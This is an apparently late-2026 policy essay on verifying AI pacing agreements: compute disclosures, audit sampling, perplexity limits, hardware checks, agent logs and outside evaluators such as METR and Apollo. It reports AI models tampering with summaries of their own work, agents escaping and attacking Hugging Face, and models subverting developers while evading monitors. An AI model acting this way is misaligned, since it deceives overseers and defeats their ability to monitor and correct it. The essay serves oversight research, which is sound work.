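SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy,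 the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The dispute was over what the framework required and how autonomous the model was, and outsiders could judge only the first question well. Anyone can read the framework, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought its wording was clear. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. A regulator with access to OpenAI's internal tests could judge the model's autonomy better than The Midas Project could.

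California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. If rivals had agreed to the same framework, they could have settled what "high" risk required before anyone released a model. SB 53 instead lets each developer write its own rules, so a rival that accuses a developer of breaking its rules must first argue about what those rules mean.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

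Some developers already have a private channel for warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose six member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its executive director (Meserole, 2026). Four of them also signed the White House Accord. The Accord's other two signatories, xAI and Nvidia, are not members of the Forum.

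The members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says it covers:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or tamper with them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and the ability of models to act autonomously.

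The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also announces plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum.

The three categories do not include breaches of agreements. The Forum also treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company typically reports to an authority. A member whose agent escaped could warn the others about the software flaw the agent had exploited without telling them that the escape breached an agreement. The categories also would not require the member to disclose how much computing power it had used on its next model.

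That limited scope has some advantages. Companies share vulnerabilities more readily when a warning isn't also an admission of fault, and they all benefit from fixing the flaw. But outsiders know little about how well members cooperate. According to a comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether or how anyone enforces it.

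### The antitrust limit

American competition law restricts what developers can agree to and what they can safely tell each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, including price fixing and plain limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

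A court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that even a compelling safety justification would probably not save an agreement whose only purpose was to hold back production. A joint investment in safety research would look very different, provided each company still set its own timetable. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more hopeful about pacing. According to Clubic, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

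Exchanging information can also be illegal, because rivals that know each other's plans may be able to slow down together without a formal agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares incident reports and technical warnings to the cyber threat information that federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It treats release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier to share. A developer can therefore warn others about a rival's runaway agent at fairly low legal risk. But to show that a rival exceeded a training limit, the developer would need the sort of data that competitors are supposed to keep from each other.

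Publicly accusing another company of breaking a pacing agreement could create a further problem, because it would confirm that the agreement existed. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (under the name SpaceXAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. These statements may fall well short of an agreement in law, but an accusation that a company had broken the agreement would acknowledge that there was one.

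Existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it was not written for agreements to slow down. The FTC and DOJ's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, as Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) describes.

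*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspects them of seeking protection from competitors. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern and said his department was considering new guidance.

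Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. In a business review letter, the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert doubted that the agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition. Guidance also governs only how the agencies use their own powers, so companies could still face private lawsuits.

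A developer that took evidence of a rival's breach to a regulator would face less antitrust risk than one that raised it at a meeting of competitors. US courts generally protect a company from antitrust liability when it petitions the government, even if it hopes to hurt a competitor, unless the petition is a sham.

A neutral private body would not have the same protection, but it could limit what rivals learn. Each company could give it confidential figures on training, and the body could tell the others only whether that company had stayed within the limit. A developer that suspected another could ask the body to investigate without seeing the other's plans. The limit itself would still need a legal basis, because careful monitoring doesn't make an illegal agreement legal.

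## Checking reports against compute records and logs

A neutral body that collects confidential training figures still has to check whether they are true. This is easier if the figures must agree with other records that would be hard to falsify. Watson and Pauly could correct China's reported fish catches using the depth and temperature of the sea, which local officials could not control. AI companies leave comparable evidence in their chip purchases, electricity bills and logs of the jobs their chips run.

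Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which could run for 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks. If its logs account for only 27 million, the company has to explain the other 6.6 million. If it says the chips were idle, that can be checked against the power company's meter readings, because idle chips use much less electricity. A false explanation would have to fit the logs, the purchase records and the meter readings. A count of incidents is harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the total should be.

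Compute is also practical to inspect because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), its amount and allocation can be verified now or in the near future, and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing proposal other than switching off the chips needs compute disclosures, statements of how a company divided its computing power among uses in a given period. This includes proposals whose rules don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised to wait before using a new model internally could break the promise on chips that nobody monitored. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the argument.

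### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

A detailed design for such disclosures came a week later from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It works as follows:

1. The company logs every job, with the hours it used, the type of chip, when it ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model, how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it processed, and whether the output later went into training.
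2. The company converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, then 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500.
3. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Anything that helps to make models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer.
4. The company estimates how much compute was idle because of spare chips, downtime or new equipment that wasn't yet in use.
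5. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects drawn at random from the work it classed as non-capabilities.
6. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen then want companies to move compute away from capabilities research. Their example shows an imaginary company before and after the change:

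| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share, which is the sum of the second and fourth rows, falls from 66% to 20%. (One caption describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the column adds up to 100% only if they are separate.) Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

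A disclosure is more credible if the company faces penalties for getting it wrong. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure first in the company's safety framework under California's SB 53, then moving it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with heavier penalties. They think this would prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

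Fortnightly disclosures could also help to test Anthropic's claim that it delayed pretraining by six weeks for safety, a period that three disclosures would cover. If capabilities research kept its usual share of compute throughout, the company probably used the pretraining chips for other capabilities experiments. If the share fell, an auditor could check the purchase records to see whether the company chose to wait or its new chips arrived late.

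### How far off a disclosure could be

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They worry most that a company could classify capabilities work as something else or use computing power held elsewhere. Neither requires an outright lie. A manager who is close to a limit will tend to put a project that is hard to classify in the convenient category. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either, so that somebody is answerable if it is. They also recognise that executives could lie, or that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

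They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to beat the system. Nobody has tested this estimate in practice. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted. An auditor could still tell that company apart from one that used 66%, but would struggle to tell whether a company under a 15% cap had used 15% or 20%. Disclosures would therefore be much better at confirming a large cut than at settling a close dispute between rivals.

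Classifying research may be the hardest part of checking these reports. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, predicted that regulators would find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work and most projects will probably involve both. It suggested avoiding the question by requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

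Publication might also discourage safety researchers from testing their ideas on the company's best models and code if doing so would reveal trade secrets. Their research would then be less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

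### What a sample can catch

No auditor can read every job, so much depends on how many it reads and how it chooses them. Suppose that a share f of the compute under examination has the wrong label. The auditor draws n samples at random in proportion to compute, which makes a project that used ten times as much compute ten times as likely to come up. If the auditor always recognises mislabelled work when it sees it, the chance that every sample misses it is

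**(1 − f)^n**

If 2% of the compute is mislabelled, 30 samples will miss it 55% of the time, and 150 samples about 5% of the time.

Auditors won't always recognise what they see. If they recognise mislabelled work with probability r, the formula becomes **(1 − r × f)^n**. The table gives the results when f is 2%:

| Chance of recognising mislabelled work (r) | Chance that 30 samples miss it | Chance that 150 samples miss it | Samples needed to cut the chance to 5% |
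|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 5% | about 150 |
| 50% | 74% | 22% | about 300 |
| 20% | 89% | 55% | about 750 |

An auditor who recognises only a fifth of mislabelled work needs 150 samples to do as well as a perfect auditor does with 30. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes each sample is an independent chance to notice the problem. If an auditor doesn't understand a line of research well enough to see that it improves capabilities, drawing more samples from it won't help. Adding a specialist to the team could help more than adding a hundred samples.

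If disclosures are regular, an auditor is much more likely to detect mislabelling that continues for months than the figure for a single disclosure suggests. One who draws 30 new samples every two weeks will have drawn 150 after ten weeks.

An auditor learns more by sampling each category of work separately than by drawing one small sample from the whole company. Dean and Larsen's 30 descriptions come only from projects that the company has classed as non-capabilities. In their example without pacing, other R&D uses 4% of the company's compute. If half of that work were mislabelled, 30 samples from this category would almost certainly include some of it, even though it would account for only 2% of the company's total compute.

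Inspectors could check all of the biggest jobs and a random sample of the rest. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests auditing the jobs that use the most compute to see whether they are capabilities research. If 50 jobs used 60% of a company's compute, checking all 50 would leave 40% to cover by sampling.

If an auditor who never misjudges a sample checks 30 samples and finds no mislabelled work, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 10% of the compute is mislabelled. With 150 clean samples, that figure falls to about 2%. One mislabelled project doesn't prove that anyone lied. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, so the auditor should also sample the capabilities category and check whether the errors mostly favour the company.

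### Perplexity as a pacing measure

Compute is an input to AI development, and companies keep finding ways to get more out of it. If a company cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 33% but became twice as efficient, its models could improve as fast as before. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, a measure closer to the result of development.

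A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token in a document. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text that they kept out of its training data, and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

**log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability)**

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted everything with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

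The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for that model. He expects more "transformative" abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a log-perplexity limit that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

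The measure has two advantages for a pacing agreement. It works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model, and it stays useful longer than most benchmarks, which can't be used to compare new models once they all score nearly full marks.

The largest gap in perplexity as a measure is that it leaves out what happens after pretraining. Developers train their models to reason step by step, which greatly increases what the models can do but, as Pachocki acknowledges, doesn't lower their perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based only on perplexity would have captured very little of the change that reasoning models brought.

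thezvi also doubts that the graph shows lower perplexity causing the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. This makes it hard to choose a limit for a good reason. The choice gets harder as models improve, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that floor, Pachocki expects smaller and smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

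Companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 on tokens that average four bytes, and another has 0.6 on tokens that average three. The second looks better, but both come to 0.2 per byte, so they predict the text equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, and the two companies' scores were directly comparable because they divide text the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte for comparisons with other companies, which would also need a different set of test data.

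Each company currently computes its own score. OpenAI's test data is a fixed snapshot of its internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders would need both that code and OpenAI's unreleased models to repeat the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurement method. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible.

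Other developers may be reluctant to publish. METR used benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models in a report on how fast the company is improving its models, but Anthropic redacted much of the report before publication. An Anthropic co-founder said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

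If companies agreed on a limit, a neutral evaluator would have to keep the test data secret and run the test on every company's newest models. Companies normally want their models to do well on tests, but a company close to the limit would prefer a worse score. If compute logs showed a very large training run but the evaluator had received no new model to test, the evaluator would know to ask for it.

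### Hardware and physical checks

A company's job logs come from software that the company controls. An American auditor backed by a court may be able to rely on them, but a government checking on a foreign rival would want evidence directly from the chips and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) divides the possible checks into those built into chips, those that use separate equipment, and those that rely on people. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements and argues that their political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify them.

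**Chip registers** are the simplest check, and parts of one already exist. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The same rule requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered buyers if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. For now, the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the US. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* doubts whether the department will enforce it.

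A pacing agreement would need a much more complete register. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections. It compares this to how the US already regulates medicines such as Xanax. Inspectors could use a complete register to find out where the chips were and who owned them, but they would need other checks to find out what the chips were doing.

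Outside inspection of a data centre has at least one precedent. Alvarez & Marsal, the consultancy that published *Verifying The Stack* (2026), serves as a Commerce Department-approved security consultant for a deployment of AI chips at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Because the role concerns security, it is evidence that a government can get an outsider into a data centre, but not that the outsider could classify research once inside.

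Power measurements can test whether as many chips are idle as a company claims. Suppose that each of 100,000 chips draws one kilowatt when busy and a fifth of that when idle. If 30% are idle, the chips should draw about 76 megawatts in total. A reading of 98 megawatts would mean that nearly all of them were working. Electricity meters are ordinary equipment, but a meter for a whole building also measures the power used by cooling and other machines. Baker and colleagues consider sensors that would estimate the amount of computing from physical signals such as power. These sensors need more development, and even a perfect reading of total power would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

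Network monitoring could help show whether chips are training a model or answering customers. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, whereas chips that answer customers usually work in much smaller groups. A device on the cables could record how much data moves between which chips. The distinction is less clear than it used to be, because developers now run their models extensively to produce material for further training. Companies already use network taps for other purposes, but it is difficult to build one that a rival would trust and that couldn't leak a company's models or its customers' conversations.

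**Re-running sampled work** checks whether a job matches its log entry. An inspector picks a random piece of a logged job, runs it again with the same code, data and starting point, and compares the results. Re-running 1% of the work would take about 1% more compute. But rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, or even in two runs on the same chip. Inspectors would need either a way to make the results match exactly or a rule for how much difference to accept. They would also need somewhere secure to store the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

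**Certificates from the chip** would be records of what the chip ran, signed by the chip itself. Some chips can already sign a statement about the software loaded on them, so a customer can check a rented machine before sending it private data. It would be much harder to certify a training run spread over thousands of chips, and to convince a foreign government that an owner with the chips in its own building hasn't tampered with them.

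These checks cover each other's gaps. Re-running a job can expose a false description of it, but only if the company logged the job. Registers and power readings can show that there is more computing than the logs account for, though not what it was for. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, one example of a claim that such systems should eventually prove is that certain chips are only running finished models and not training new ones. The paper describes a field that is still developing basic components and pilots. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US to accelerate this work now, even though they aren't certain that slowing AI development would be worthwhile. That seems sensible, since an agreement signed in a crisis would have to rely on whatever checks existed at the time.

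### Logs of what agents did

Someone investigating an incident needs to know what the agent read, what it did and in what order. A log of these things is most useful if nobody can change it unnoticed. One common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it changes and the later entries no longer match. The company can also give the latest code to an outsider every day, so that it can't rewrite the whole log without being noticed. These methods protect existing entries, but they can't reveal an event that the company never recorded.

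The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. One of OpenAI's models tampered with the summaries of its own work, so a summary written by the agent under investigation is weak evidence.

Attribution here means tracing an action to a particular agent and its developer. A company could have its network attach a signed identifier to every request an agent sends to the outside world. A victim that noticed something strange, as Hugging Face did in July, could then tell which company to contact, and that company could find the exact job. An agent that escaped by an unexpected route might send requests without the identifier, but investigators could still match the victim's records to the developer's by time and network address.

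Dean and Larsen's logs would record, for each research job, which agent started it and which other agents it started in turn. For an incident involving 1,200 agents, these records would show whether the agents all came from one test or from several.

Good logs could also settle some disputes over counting. If two companies disagree about whether a web page directed an agent or only influenced it, a copy of what the agent read is better evidence than either company's description. However, some logs will have gaps because some customers pay for arrangements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. Dean and Larsen's design doesn't require transcripts in those cases.

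An outsider can estimate how complete a company's tally is by matching records. Suppose researchers find 20 incidents on their own, and 12 of them were already in the company's tally. The tally then probably contains about 60% of the incidents of that kind. It may contain a smaller share of the incidents that leave no trace outside the company, since the researchers could not have found those.

Compute records are much less useful for finding incidents, because most incidents use very little compute. A model needs no more chips to submit a real visa application than to fill in a practice copy. Each of the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September could have happened inside a job the company had logged, measured and classified correctly.

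Even the Hugging Face attack would have been hard to see in compute records. If each of the 1,200 agents had kept one chip busy for three days, they would have used 86,400 chip-hours, or about a quarter of one per cent of what 100,000 chips can do in two weeks. The agents were also supposed to be running, because OpenAI had started them for a cybersecurity evaluation, so an accurate compute disclosure for July would have listed the whole episode as research. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) names METR and Redwood Research as the outside groups that investigated the attack. They had to study how the agents behaved and what they wrote to each other.

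Compute records can at least show how much effort a company puts into looking for incidents. Anthropic says it devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. An auditor could check that figure the same way as the rest of a disclosure. If the company reported fewer incidents the following year but had also halved its monitoring, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the company's models had improved.

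## Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

An outsider can check a company's logs only if the company lets them in, and the company usually decides who that outsider is. Accountants who audit listed companies have to follow detailed rules on independence. AI has no settled equivalent, so a developer can call almost any outside checker independent. Four questions help to show how independent a checker really is:

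1. **Who chooses the checker?** A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and replace it if it turns out to be strict.
2. **Who pays?** Fees are the obvious concern, but free use of a company's models and access to its data are also worth a lot to a research organisation.
3. **What may the checker see?** An auditor who sees only what the company selects can give an accurate account of a misleading sample.
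4. **What may the checker publish?** If the company can delete the evidence, readers have to take the conclusions on trust.

The White House Accord requires an independent external auditor or evaluator but doesn't define "independent." Someone who sells AI audits and might profit from stricter rules has raised this objection, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the Accord. A signatory could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by choosing a firm that does badly on all four tests.

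### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, ran a much longer study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks.

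METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. According to the passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic refused a small number of requests for information.

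Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what the model has to do and grade the result. The estimates varied a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
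| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the index's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

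METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls little weight. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results, and many experiments lead nowhere.

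The main weakness on the third test is that METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't repeat Anthropic's benchmark measurements. It could check Anthropic's interpretation of its scores much better than the scores themselves. Re-running a random tenth of the tests on those models would have helped METR check the scores.

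### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. It also said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

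METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Anthropic did express some doubt in the public report. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had lowered its confidence in the judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

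The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

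Part of the difficulty is that two different ratios can both be called a doubling. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in the past. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compares the current speed of research with what it would be without AI. Suppose progress has risen from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would now be 1.2 units a year, assuming AI contributed nothing in the earlier period. Progress would then be twice what it was in the past, but only about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI.

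The dispute also shows why a threshold needs a rule about uncertainty. Without one, a company can choose after the fact how much doubt to allow itself. If it thought that the true factor was equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.4, its central estimate would be 1.95, and it could say that the factor hadn't reached two, even though there would be a 44% chance that it had. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, the policy could count it as crossed once that chance reaches, say, 20%.

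Without METR, outsiders would have known only the public sentence. This is good evidence that an outside reader who sees the private version of a company's report can correct the impression the public version gives. But the correction didn't come until November, and by then Anthropic had newer and more capable models.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the redacted version of a report of about 100 pages that METR gave Anthropic. The terms let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether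 a finding depended on redacted evidence.

These terms are much better for readers than silent deletion, because readers at least know where evidence is missing. But they still can't judge that evidence themselves. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team didn't agree on everything, so another competent group might have reached a different number from the same material.

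Anthropic wanted to protect its commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

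There are plausible reasons to keep the evidence from other developers. A description of what made research twice as fast would be very useful to a competitor, and a safety report that sped up the whole industry would be a poor result. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the evidence from a government that can keep it secret. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A less confrontational option would be for a second evaluator to read it under the same confidentiality terms and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

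Anthropic does not seem to have used its redaction rights to hide bad news in general. The published text suggests that the company may have crossed its own threshold, which is awkward for a company about to sell shares. But outsiders cannot tell whether the passages redacted as commercial secrets contained other awkward facts.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's assessment ended in October and was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic promised in September. The embedded evaluators are supposed to stay and to have employee-like access. Their work is supposed to include assessing the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms.

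On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

| Test | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's first phase |
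|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic invited METR | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR took no fee, but Anthropic supplied free tokens | The commitment leaves this open | METR takes no fee for risk assessments; OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and compute |
| What they may see | Internal records and about 15 interviews, with some requests refused | "Employee-like" access in principle, less in practice according to thezvi | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation, including models, code, training data and staff |
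| What they may publish | Their main conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything not public | They are to report incidents; the commitment leaves redaction open | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

OpenAI's publication terms for Apollo look somewhat better than those METR accepted at Anthropic. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

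Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then learn that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is in effect an incident count of zero, and it depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors would catch only 30% of attempts, finding none would be weak evidence that none occurred.

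A four-month project with an agreed list of questions is useful, but it differs from what Amodei described. An evaluator who stays can notice that a monitor's alert rate has suddenly dropped or ask why a promised fix hasn't appeared, while a visitor studying training incentives may never look at either. thezvi thinks companies are holding back partly because full access exposes their intellectual property and is expensive and annoying to arrange.

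Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Still, a developer that gives four organisations access to its unreleased models has four more places to protect. That is a fair reason to make evaluators work on company machines, but not to withhold incident logs from them.

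### The case against METR

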